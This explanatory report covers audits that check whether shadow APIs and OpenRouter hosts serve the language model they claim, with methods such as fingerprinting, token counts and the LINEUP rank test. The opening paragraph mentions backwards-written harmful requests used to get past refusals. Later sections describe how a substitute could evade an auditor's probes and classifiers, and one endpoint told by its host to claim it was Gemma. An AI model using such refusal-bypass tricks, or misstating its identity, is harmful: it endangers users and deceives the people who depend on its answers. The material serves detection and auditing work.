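If a shadow API doesn't behave like the official one, a paper that relies on it can reach the wrong conclusion. In one test, the researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Flash harmful requests written backwards, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. The official API's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the three shadow APIs scored 0.67 to 0.68. A safety study that used one of these services would have made the official model look safer than it is.

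### Eleven mismatches at three services

The researchers chose three services, which they call A, E and H, because they were popular, open to the public and offered all the models under study. Between September and December 2025, they tested three GPT models, three Gemini models and two DeepSeek models at each service, 24 endpoints in total.

The audit identified models with LLMmap, which compares replies to a fixed set of questions with stored signatures. It added 18 newer models to LLMmap's database, for a total of 60. LLMmap correctly identified all eight models from their official API replies. For 11 of the 24 shadow API endpoints (45.83%), it identified a different model from the one claimed. Another three endpoints matched the claimed model but were unusually far from its signature.

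The 11 mismatches differ a good deal in what they suggest.

| Model that LLMmap named | Endpoints | Cases (service) |
|---|---|---|
| Small open model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B (A and E); GPT-4o mini as Qwen2.5-7B (H); DeepSeek-Chat as Gemma 2 9B (H) |
| Larger or newer relative of the claimed model | 4 | GPT-4o mini as GPT-4o (A); GPT-5 mini as GPT-5 (H); Gemini 2.0 Flash as Gemini 2.5 Flash (A and E) |
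| Non-reasoning version of the claimed model | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner as DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) |
| Older version of the claimed model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A) |

Only the first group looks like the classic fraud, in which a customer pays for an expensive model and gets a cheap one. The best-supported case is GPT-4o mini at service H. Its replies were closer to Qwen2.5-7B's signature (a distance of 17.4) than the official GPT-4o mini's replies were to GPT-4o mini's own signature (20.0). Its accuracy also dropped sharply on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which is consistent with a switch to Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it solved 3% of the problems, compared with 14% for the official GPT-4o mini. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the two models scored 43% and 45%, so a customer who checked the service only with GPQA would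 probably have noticed nothing.

The evidence of substitution is much weaker for the two GPT-5 endpoints that LLMmap identified as GLM-4-9B. GLM-4-9B was the nearest model in the database, but the endpoints' distances from its signature were 20.9 and 23.5, further than any official endpoint was from its own signature. Their accuracy on AIME was also only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. A model with nine billion parameters could hardly come that close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics, even if, as the researchers suggest, a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests. The endpoints probably differed from the official API in some way, but they are unlikely to have been running GLM-4-9B.

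The second group makes little sense as fraud, since larger and newer models usually cost more. Google charges three times as much for input to Gemini 2.5 Flash as to 2.0 Flash, and about six times as much for output. Service A charged about seven times the official price for 2.0 Flash, so it could have served 2.5 Flash at a profit. Service E charged less than the official price of 2.0 Flash, so it would have lost money on every request it served with 2.5 Flash unless it paid well below list price. LLMmap may have confused related models in some of these cases.

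DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning on and off respectively. Services A and H may therefore have served the right weights with the wrong setting. The difference still matters to customers, because service A's accuracy on AIME was 39 points lower than the official DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

### Equality tests and a check with known models

The researchers also applied Gao and colleagues' equality test, which checks whether two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. They compared each endpoint with the official API on two to four sets of prompts, and the test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. All 11 endpoints that LLMmap had identified as another model failed at least once, but so did seven of the 13 it had identified as the claimed model. The equality test therefore supports the finding that many shadow APIs don't reproduce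 the official service, but not LLMmap's identification of the substitute models.

To find out how often the two methods make mistakes, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own. Three served the claimed model, and the other three served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash as 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Method | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
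| Equality test | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a false-positive rate of 3%, LLMmap would flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. The real rate could be much higher, because the check varied only the model, while a reseller might also add a system prompt or change other settings. LLMmap's developers measured roughly 82% accuracy on newly added models under varied settings. At that accuracy, it would misidentify about four of 24 honest endpoints. Some of the 11 mismatches could therefore be the claimed model in an unfamiliar configuration.

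The researchers caution that a match with another model is evidence, but not proof, that the endpoint runs that model. They use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the model a service claims to sell and the one its replies resemble, and say the term doesn't imply intent to deceive.

### The right model with the wrong results

An endpoint can also match the claimed model and still perform badly. LLMmap identified all three shadow API endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. The official model scored 83.82%. Their accuracy on a test of legal reasoning was 40 to 43 points lower than the official model's.

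The researchers suspect that the services had switched off the model's reasoning or sharply limited it to save money. The evidence is mixed, because the equality test found no difference on AIME, where a cut in reasoning should be easy to see. All three services agreed with the official API on nearly the same share of the medical questions, about 49.6%, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a difference in how the services handled these particular requests.

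Across the 24 endpoints, a service's price had no clear relationship to how much accuracy its customers lost.

### Ninety-six endpoints on OpenRouter

In October 2026, Parikh audited OpenRouter, a more open market where hosting companies' prices for the same model can differ thirtyfold. He directed his requests to one host at a time and asked each endpoint his 96 everyday questions four times. The 96 endpoints he could score served 13 open models, according to their hosts. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

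Parikh first worked out which of 94 models was most likely to have given each endpoint's one-word answers. For 92 of the 96 endpoints, the most likely model was the claimed one.

He then compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and found 22 that differed, including the four mismatches. The other 18 still resembled the claimed model more than any other model. Settings explain some of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 endpoints, never at three, and on 38% of requests at one.

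Parikh had collected his reference answers through OpenRouter without choosing a host, so some could have come from the endpoints he was auditing. He therefore retested each endpoint he could against a new profile built only from other hosts that had matched. The four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 other endpoints still matched.

He ran two more rounds four days after the audit, one without a system prompt and one with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

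| Claimed model | Best match in the audit | Rank of claimed model | Best matches four days later | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st | Gemma 4 31B both times | Gemma 4 31B |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Kimi K2 both times | Probably K2.5 without reasoning |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Mixtral 8x22B, then Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved |
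| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Grok 4.5 both times | Unresolved |

The mismatches also differed in strength. At the Maverick endpoint, the answers to an average question were about 1,100 times as likely to come from Gemma 4 as from Maverick. At the DeepSeek endpoint, they were only 1.3 times as likely to come from Qwen as from DeepSeek.

### What the bill reveals

Parikh's second source of evidence was the number of input tokens on each bill. Hosts of the same model use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so they should bill the same number for the same message. A higher number usually means that the host has added text, such as a system prompt. It could also mean that the endpoint serves a different model, because developers use different tokenizers.

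All four mismatched endpoints billed more tokens than other hosts of the claimed model. Fifteen matching endpoints did too, so a higher count alone is not evidence of substitution.

Developers' own models can also receive added text. Through OpenRouter, the question "What is today's date?" was billed as 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7, though it takes 12 tokens with GPT-4o. A normal bill does not rule out added text. Four GPT models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave the correct date although their bills showed no extra tokens, so the date must have reached them without appearing on the bill.

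### Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick

Parikh sent the Maverick endpoint three messages, three times each. He sent the same messages to two other Maverick hosts and compared the bills with those for Gemma 4.

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about today's date | 20 tokens | 20 | 15 |
| Request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 tokens | 43 | 40 |
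| Question about its name and developer | 24 tokens | 24 | 21 |

For each message, the suspect endpoint billed exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would have. A hidden system prompt on a genuine Maverick endpoint can't easily explain this. A fixed prompt would add the same number of tokens to every message, but the difference from Maverick was five tokens for the first message and three for the others.

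The endpoint also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and it named Google as its trainer in all three answers about its instructions. The other two hosts' models always named Llama and Meta. A model's description of itself is weak evidence on its own, but here it agrees with the one-word answers and the token counts. These three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so it's hard to think of an honest configuration that would produce all three.

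The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts. Within a week of Parikh's report, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. None of this shows whether the provider had substituted the model deliberately or made a configuration mistake.

Customers who requested Maverick could have received Gemma without knowing it. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host, and four of the bills showed the suspect endpoint's token counts.

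### Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning off

The mismatched Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered like Kimi K2, an earlier version that doesn't reason before it answers. The endpoint's replies had a median length of three tokens and contained no reasoning, while replies from the other K2.5 hosts always included reasoning.

The endpoint also billed 19 more input tokens than the others. When Parikh supplied his own system prompt, the excess fell to one token, which suggests his prompt had replaced one the host normally adds. But the answers still matched Kimi K2, so the host's prompt didn't cause the mismatch.

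Parikh then switched off reasoning at the other K2.5 hosts. The three that gave usable answers now matched Kimi K2 as well. The simplest explanation is that the suspect endpoint served the claimed model without reasoning. But the older Kimi K2 would give much the same answers, so this test can't rule out that the endpoint served Kimi K2 instead.

### Two unresolved cases

Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closest to those of Mistral Small 2603, a later release, in two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name, or the claimed model with a hidden prompt. A hidden prompt could explain why the endpoint always billed 12 extra tokens, even when Parikh supplied his own prompt. Token counts can't distinguish the two releases, because Mistral's API bills the same number for both. Asking the model who developed it doesn't help either,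 since the answer would be Mistral for both.

The evidence on the DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint is contradictory. Its best match changed from Qwen to Grok between runs, so neither is a convincing candidate. It billed 79 extra tokens, but so did two other hosts whose models matched DeepSeek. It also wrote 2,100 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning on questions where another host that also billed 79 extra tokens wrote 42 to 485. Its reasoning mentioned an instruction saying that Google had trained it and discussed whether it could call itself Gemma, but its replies named DeepSeek.

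The token counts fit DeepSeek's tokenizer with a fixed prompt added, which is evidence against the model being Gemma. A fine-tuned version of V4 Flash could explain both the counts and the unusual reasoning, but Parikh didn't test this.

### Ten diverging pairs of hosts

Bruckner had found larger differences between OpenRouter's hosts in July 2026. He compared 34 pairs of hosts, each pair serving the same model, and the answers of ten pairs (29%) diverged strongly. He counted a pair as diverging strongly if its answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is near the bottom of the range for different models, so Bruckner overstates the result when he says these hosts differ more than two distinct models typically do.

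The largest divergence was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.716, well above the median of 0.463 for different models. GPT-4 also differed between OpenAI's API and Microsoft's Azure (0.392), although Azure is an official distributor.

A divergence doesn't show which of the two hosts departs from the original model, or whether both do. Bruckner lists several innocent explanations. One host may have newer weights, may have rounded the original weights with the developer's permission, or may store and reuse replies. He looked for signs of stored replies, such as identical answers that arrived almost instantly, and found none.

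Bruckner's data also include failures unrelated to model substitution. In 14 combinations of model and host, the host ignored the instruction to switch off reasoning. One model's only host returned an error whenever a question asked for a number, but answered all other questions normally. An auditor who compares only the text of the replies can easily overlook such problems.

### Why the failure rates differ

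The audits count different things as failures, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. The contrast is clearer when the results of identifying a model are separated from the results of comparing it with a reference.

| Audit | Endpoints | Best match was another model | Replies differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 | 11 (46%) | 18 (75%) in at least one test |
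| Parikh | 96 | 4 (4%) | 22 (23%) |

The shadow APIs did several times worse by either measure, probably partly because the two markets differ. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, and OpenRouter's customers can see which host answered and compare it with others. A reseller of GPT-5 has to get the model from someone else. If it charges less than OpenAI, as service E did, it needs a cheaper source or a cheaper model. Its customers can't see where their requests go, and many can't check the answers against the official API.

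The two audits also used different methods. Parikh compared 384 short answers from each endpoint with reference answers he had collected through the same marketplace. The shadow API audit used far fewer replies and took its reference signatures from official APIs, so a reseller's added prompt or changed setting could more easily lead LLMmap to the wrong model. Parikh also followed up each mismatch and found a likely innocent explanation for one of the four. If the same follow-up had been possible for the 11 shadow endpoints, some of their mismatches would probably have turned out to be configuration differences too.

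Both samples are narrow. The 24 shadow endpoints came from only three services, so one operator's practices could affect eight results, and the researchers don't extend their findings to the other 14 services. Three models accounted for more than half of Parikh's endpoints, and no endpoint served a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was in both audits, so it comes closest to a direct comparison. All 13 of its OpenRouter endpoints matched, but four of the six shadow API endpoints that claimed to serve it, with or without reasoning, did not. The numbers are small and the audits were about a year apart, but the results suggest that the choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap.

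### What an auditor can conclude from a mismatch

A mismatch shows that an endpoint's replies resemble another model's more than the claimed model's under the test's conditions. Before calling the mismatch a substitution, an auditor should repeat the test on another day and compare the endpoint with the claimed model in other configurations, especially with reasoning switched off. If the best match changes between runs, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the auditor shouldn't name a substitute.

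More answers to the same questions can't rule out a configuration difference, so the auditor also needs a different kind of evidence, such as the token counts in the Maverick case. A difficult exam can also help. The AIME results, for example, made it unlikely that GLM-4-9B had been substituted for GPT-5.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing live customer conversations to Claude and training on the replies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's internet regulator is investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's Threat Intelligence team found the rerouting while investigating misuse of Claude. The allegation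 therefore rests on Anthropic's own investigation, not on an outside audit of the two companies' chatbots.

Even firm evidence of a substitution doesn't establish intent. An auditor can report that an endpoint sold as Maverick served Gemma 4, but needs the provider's records or an admission to say that the provider meant to deceive its customers.

Customers can act on much weaker evidence, because they can switch to another service without accusing anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends that researchers avoid an endpoint if it fails any of several checks, including identification, an equality test and a test of whether its accuracy is stable. This rule would reject some honest services, but that is reasonable for the sake of reliable research. It also recommends repeating a few probes every day or every few thousand requests, because a relay that passes today can send tomorrow's requests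 to a different model.

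## When one model continues another's conversation

A relay can also switch models partway through a conversation, and it saves the most money on the later turns. APIs keep no memory of a conversation, so the customer's software resends all the earlier messages with each new one. If every message were equally long, the customer would send one message at the first turn, three at the second and 15 at the eighth, and the last four of eight turns would account for 75% of the messages sent. In the conversations Tian collected for *Contagious Fingerprints*, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens. A relay that used the genuine model for four turns and a cheaper one for the rest would save 52% to 61% of the bill.

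### The second model picks up the first one's fingerprint

Tian started with 200 requests from WildChat and extended each into an eight-turn conversation. A small Llama model wrote the user's later messages in advance, so they didn't depend on which model was answering. Each of 13 models answered all eight turns of every conversation. To simulate a dishonest relay, Tian kept the claimed model's first four replies and had a substitute write the other four.

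The claimed models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The substitutes included cheaper models from the same developers (Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3 and several open models.

A neural text classifier then judged the fifth reply without seeing the earlier ones. The table shows how often it rejected the substitute's reply as not coming from the claimed model, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of genuine replies.

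| Claimed model | Substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After taking over | After taking over, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Haiku | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Sonnet | MiniMax | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| Sol | Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Sol | DeepSeek | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Sol | MiniMax | 68% | 45% | 57% |

Substitutes for Sonnet became much harder to detect after the switch, but Luna and DeepSeek remained easy to detect when they replaced Sol. An n-gram classifier did much worse after the switch whether the claimed model was Sonnet or Sol. When DeepSeek was the substitute, the classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 45% for Sonnet and from 83% to 43% for Sol.

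Retraining the classifier on conversations in which the model changed recovered much of the loss for DeepSeek but little for Haiku, although the new training data included both. The data did not include MiniMax, and retraining didn't help at all when MiniMax replaced Sonnet. Tian concludes that retraining works only for substitutes seen in training. That is slightly too strong, because retraining raised detection by 12 percentage points when MiniMax replaced Sol, but an auditor can't count on such a gain with an unfamiliar substitute.

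### Why the fingerprint changes

Tian measured the effect in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds the classifier gives to the claimed model. Continuing the claimed model's conversation raised a substitute's score by an average of 6.5 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 680. For example, an increase of this size would raise the classifier's estimate of the chance that a reply came from the claimed model from 0.1% to 40%.

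To find the cause, Tian altered the first four replies, left the user's fifth message unchanged, and measured how the substitute's next reply changed. Tian fixed the hypotheses before generating the main data.

When another model restated the earlier replies in its own words, the effect shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 logits, depending on which model did the rewriting. The content was largely the same, so much of the effect must have come from the wording. However, two people who checked a sample of the rewritten replies found that 6% to 18% had lost something important, which weakens this evidence.

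In a stronger test, Tian rewrote the earlier replies in the style of a third model. The substitute's next reply then moved towards that third model, whose odds rose about sevenfold. They still rose about threefold after Tian excluded short rewrites, which were more likely to have lost content. A general change in behaviour when continuing another model's text would not explain a shift towards this particular model.

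Formatting is part of the style. Removing bold, heading and list markup from the earlier replies eliminated 63% of the effect when the substitute was a cheaper model from the same developer, but only 23% when it was an open model. Copied phrases don't explain the effect. Only 1.3% of the 8-grams in DeepSeek's replies occurred earlier in the conversation, and masking them made no difference.

The effect was still 6.2 logits six turns after the switch, but only 1.5 when the user moved on to an unrelated task. In two of the four model pairs Tian tested with real users' messages, the effect was also smaller than in scripted conversations, falling from 8.4 to 4.4 logits in one pair and from 8.1 to 2.4 in the other. The scripted conversations may therefore exaggerate how well a substitute blends in.

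Other research supports the explanation that models imitate the style of a conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one side of dialogues from films, radio interviews and everyday life. The models usually matched the previous message's length and vocabulary more closely than a randomly chosen line did, and often more closely than the original human reply. Post-trained models generally imitated less than models that had only been pre-trained. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that models talking to Claude Haiku began commenting more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do.

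One would expect this from a program that predicts the next token from all the text so far. Four replies in Claude's style make a fifth in the same style more likely, whichever model writes it.

Services also switch models for honest reasons, such as an upgrade or an outage, and the earlier model's replies can affect the quality of the new model's replies as well as their style. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the last model's success rate ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when it had written every turn itself. GPT-5 nano gained the most, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns.

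Khraishi and colleagues explained at least 70% of the variation in these changes by adding two numbers, one for how much the first model influences others and one for how the second responds to other models' text. Tian found that the same kind of sum explained 62% of the variation in the neural classifier's scores. Both numbers can differ greatly between models. When Sonnet and Sol took over conversations that open models had started, Sonnet moved towards the earlier model by 4.0 logits and Sol by 0.2.

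### Why probes flag honest models

Tian interrupted conversations at the fifth turn with probes that asked for random coin flips, digits and numbers. With a threshold set on answers from fresh conversations, the probes caught every substitute, whether or not it had taken over from another model. A model can evidently adopt another's writing style without adopting its tendency to pick certain numbers.

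But a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers. Tian tested nine models on their own long conversations, using the same kind of threshold. The probes wrongly flagged Gemma-3-27B in 100% of conversations, MiniMax in 53%, Haiku in 34%, Sonnet in 28% and Qwen3-32B in 24%. Gemma's most common digit had changed from 3 to 7, which it gave in 77% of long conversations.

Tests that compare sentences did even worse. Model Equality Testing rejected each of the nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of repetitions. Testing with LLMmap's questions flagged them 35% to 100% of the time, partly because the models' answers referred to the earlier conversation.

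In each case, the reference sample came from fresh conversations, while the tested answers came from long ones. A hidden system prompt causes the same kind of error, as Wang and colleagues found when text-based tests rejected genuine models. An auditor can correct this error by collecting reference answers from the official model after similar conversations. With this correction, the random-number probes detected 89% to 100% of substitutes without flagging too many genuine models.

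A relay might still recognise the probes and send them to the genuine model. A simple classifier recognised 98% of probes while mistaking only 1% of ordinary requests for probes. It did worse on a set of factual questions near the limit of the claimed model's knowledge, such as boiling points and the heights of mountains. It recognised none of these before it had seen an example and 40% afterwards. In Tian's version of this test, which had its own rule for setting the threshold, these questions detected 97% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of conversations without one. But the auditor first has to find enough facts that the claimed model answers consistently, and for the open model OLMo there were only six.

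### LINEUP: comparing replies to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, needs no probes. It compares the relay's ordinary reply with replies that the official model gives to exactly the same conversation.

1. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the official model the whole conversation so far, including the relay's earlier replies, and collects several reference replies.
2. A score measures how much each reply resembles the claimed model's writing. Tian mainly used the neural classifier's score.
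3. The auditor ranks the relay's reply among the reference replies.
4. After several turns, the auditor combines the ranks into one result.

With $m$ reference replies, the rank at one turn is

$$u=\frac{b+V(e+1)}{m+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of reference replies with a lower score than the relay's, $e$ is the number with the same score, and $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small $u$ means that the relay's reply looks less like the claimed model than most of the official replies do.

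Suppose the four reference replies score 1.2, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.4. If the relay's reply scores 2.5, two references are lower and none is equal, so $u=(2+V)/5$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If it scores −0.5, no reference is lower, so $u=V/5$, which lies between 0 and 0.2; with $V=0.5$, $u$ would be 0.1.

A single turn can't provide strong evidence with so few references. Even a reply that scores below all four has only a one-in-four chance of a $u$ below 0.05, so a test at the 5% level can catch at most 25% of substitutions from one turn. LINEUP therefore combines $k$ turns with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests:

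$$F=-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t.$$

For four turns, the test rejects the relay's claim if $F$ exceeds 15.5, which happens when the product of the four values is below about 0.00043. Four values of 0.1 give $F=18.4$, enough to reject the claim. If one of the four were 0.5 instead, $F$ would be 15.2, which is slightly too low to reject it.

### Why LINEUP rarely accuses an honest relay

The guarantee against false alarms depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering a set of values doesn't change their joint probability. If the relay is honest, its reply and the four references are five draws from the same model, after the same conversation and with the same settings. The relay's reply is therefore equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking. It comes last one time in five, and $V$ brings $u$ below 0.05 in a quarter of those cases, so the chance that $u$ falls below 0.05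 is exactly $\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{4}=5\%$.

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) proves that exchangeable values have evenly distributed ranks. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) shows that adding a random number, as LINEUP does, spreads the result evenly between 0 and 1, even when some scores are equal. Because the auditor draws new references at every turn, this even spread holds whatever the earlier ranks were, so Fisher's method keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level.

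This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the score. With a useless score, LINEUP would catch only about 5% of substitutes, but it would still flag only 5% of honest conversations.

LINEUP closely resembles the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, but it uses the audited conversation instead of separate prompts. It also uses the official API instead of a local copy of the model, so it works for closed models too.

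### How well LINEUP works

Tian tested LINEUP on 80 honest conversations for each of Sonnet and Sol and on 40 conversations for each of six substitutions. With four references at each of four turns, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of the honest conversations and 81% of those with a substitution. The table compares it with a fixed threshold on the same classifier's scores. Tian set that threshold using honest conversations collected at the same time and with the same settings.

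| Claimed model | Actual model | Flagged by LINEUP | Flagged by fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Sonnet | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet | Haiku | 78% | 70% |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek | 62% | 62% |
| Sonnet | MiniMax | 93% | 95% |
| Sol | Sol | 5% | 11% |
| Sol | Luna | 97% | 93% |
| Sol | DeepSeek | 97% | 97% |
| Sol | MiniMax | 57% | 42% |

LINEUP doesn't remove the substitute's resemblance to the model it replaced, and it misses more than a third of the conversations in which DeepSeek replaced Sonnet. Its overall detection rate is only slightly higher than the fixed threshold's 77%. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a collection of honest conversations, which auditors rarely have. Its lead over the threshold is also larger when the score is weak. With the n-gram classifier, it caught 75% of substitutes, compared with 55% for the fixed threshold.

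Detection improves considerably with more turns. In tests with open models, LINEUP detected every substitute after eight turns. It detected 78% to 79% when the relay had a one-in-two chance of replacing each reply, but only about 35% when the chance was one in four.

A variant that compares the replies' embeddings identified all 240 substitute conversations with Sonnet and Sol after four turns, but also flagged 5% of those without a substitute. Tian added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new conversations, but it suggests that using a single score discards useful evidence.

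The score also determines which changes count as a violation. With the classifier's score, LINEUP rarely flagged open models because of a new system prompt, lower-precision weights or a different temperature. With a score based on the claimed model's token probabilities, it flagged a temperature change every time.

Auditing four turns takes 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The larger obstacle is that customers who use a shadow API because they can't reach the official one can't collect the reference replies, so someone elsewhere would have to run the audit for them.

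The auditor also has to match the relay's reasoning setting and collect the references at about the same time as the relay's replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and LINEUP flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. Tian blames the delay, but a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag three or more of 24 about 12% of the time by chance, so the safe time gap is unknown.

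Tian's experiments cover chat, while customers mostly use relays for coding agents, which have long system prompts and run tools. LINEUP also worked in a small trial with an agent's system prompt, but only 1% of the replies called a tool and none of the tools ran.

### Can a cheaper model pass as the claimed one?

The substitutes in these experiments imitated the claimed model only because they were continuing its conversation. A dishonest provider might also disguise a substitute deliberately. Bruckner argues that such disguise has a limit, because a provider that matched a model's answers to all everyday questions would be doing something "tantamount to running" the model. A closer imitation would also save the provider less money.

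In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) prove for a simplified case that a smaller model can't fully match a larger one on every possible question after limited extra training. They also point out that a real auditor has a limited budget and often a simple classifier, so a substitute only has to look right on the questions the auditor asks. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers got cheaper models past several published tests.

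Bruckner claims only that his test makes undetected substitution more expensive, not that it makes deception impossible. This claim is reasonable, but the added expense depends on how well the provider can predict the audit.

### Secret and rotating questions

An auditor can make the audit harder to predict by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. Suppose a disguised substitute gives noticeably different answers to 10% of a large pool of questions. If the provider knows which 40 questions the auditor will ask, it can make sure none of them is in that 10%. If the auditor draws 40 at random, about four will come from that 10%, and the chance that none will is only $0.9^{40}\approx1.5\%$. One odd answer would give the auditor a reason to ask more questions, though it wouldn't prove a substitution.

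*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) provides some evidence that keeping the questions secret helps. In its experiments, someone who knew the exact questions could avoid detection completely, but someone who knew only the general method almost always failed. However, they were trying to hide a model's own fingerprint, which is a different task from imitating another model's.

Secrecy is less effective if the new questions closely resemble the old ones. The provider in Zhang, Li and Wang's study knew what kind of questions to expect but not the exact ones, and its substitutes still passed. Similarly, Tian found that one example of a type of probe was usually enough for a classifier to recognise others of that type. A secret reserve should therefore contain many kinds of questions, as well as many of each kind.

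Parikh proposes a rotating secret reserve of questions for his one-word method but didn't test it. He expects the reserve to help mainly against a provider that recognises the published questions, and he describes other evasions it might not stop.

Zhang, Li and Wang object that a credible audit must disclose its methods and questions so that others can check it. An auditor could largely answer this objection by publishing each set of questions and answers after its last use. The provider would then see the evidence against it, but too late to prepare for those questions.

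LINEUP doesn't need secret questions because it uses the customer's own messages as questions, and the relay never sees the reference replies. But a provider that knows the scoring method can still try to pass the test. In tests with open models, such a provider reduced LINEUP's detection rate from 90% to 78%, though the embedding-based variant still caught every substitute. Tian recommends keeping the scoring method private and didn't test this kind of evasion on Sonnet or Sol.

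If a provider might be deliberately disguising its model, a passed test is less reassuring, but a failed test is as informative as before, because an honest provider has no reason to disguise its model.

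## Family trees and the question of copied training data

An audit tests whether two sets of replies come from the same model. Outputs may also reveal how two different models are related. One may be a further-trained version of the other, one may have been trained on the other's replies, or both may have been trained on the same web pages. The difference matters to a customer whose vendor sells someone else's open model as its own, and to developers who accuse competitors of copying.

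### Prompts as genes

Biologists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how often each gene variant, or allele, occurs in them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies the same calculation to language models, treating each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele.

PhyloLM's prompts are lines of mathematics or computer code, cut off between the 20th and the 100th character. A good prompt leaves the model some choice, but not too much. Every model continues "May the force be with" with "you", so that prompt can't be used to distinguish models. If prompts left so much choice that no two models gave the same continuation, all models would look equally unrelated. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of each continuation. For example, "Biden" counts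 as "Bide" whether the model wrote it as one token or two.

The similarity of models $P$ and $Q$, and the distance between them, are

$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P(a\mid g)\,Q(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a Q(a\mid g)^2}}, \qquad D=-\ln S,$$

where $P(a\mid g)$ is the share of $P$'s replies to prompt $g$ that begin with continuation $a$. This is the cosine similarity that LLMmap uses for its signatures, applied to frequencies.

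Suppose one prompt has two possible continuations. Model $P$ gives them 80% and 20% of the time, and model $Q$ 60% and 40%. The top of the fraction is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$. The bottom is $\sqrt{(0.64+0.04)(0.36+0.16)}=0.595$. The similarity is therefore 0.94 and the distance 0.06. If $Q$'s frequencies were 20% and 80% instead, the similarity would fall to 0.47 and the distance would rise to 0.75.

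Small samples make models look less alike than they are. If an investigator asks model $Q$ the same question twice, the two answers match only 52% of the time, so $Q$'s average similarity to itself is 0.52. With 32 answers in each sample, the similarity is about 0.97. Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 answers each, or 4,096 short requests per model.

### From distances to a tree

Building a tree by joining the two closest models first can go wrong when some models have changed more than others. Suppose A and B come from one parent model, and C and D from another. The developers of B and D retrained their models heavily, while those of A and C changed theirs little.

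| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | | | 0.5 |

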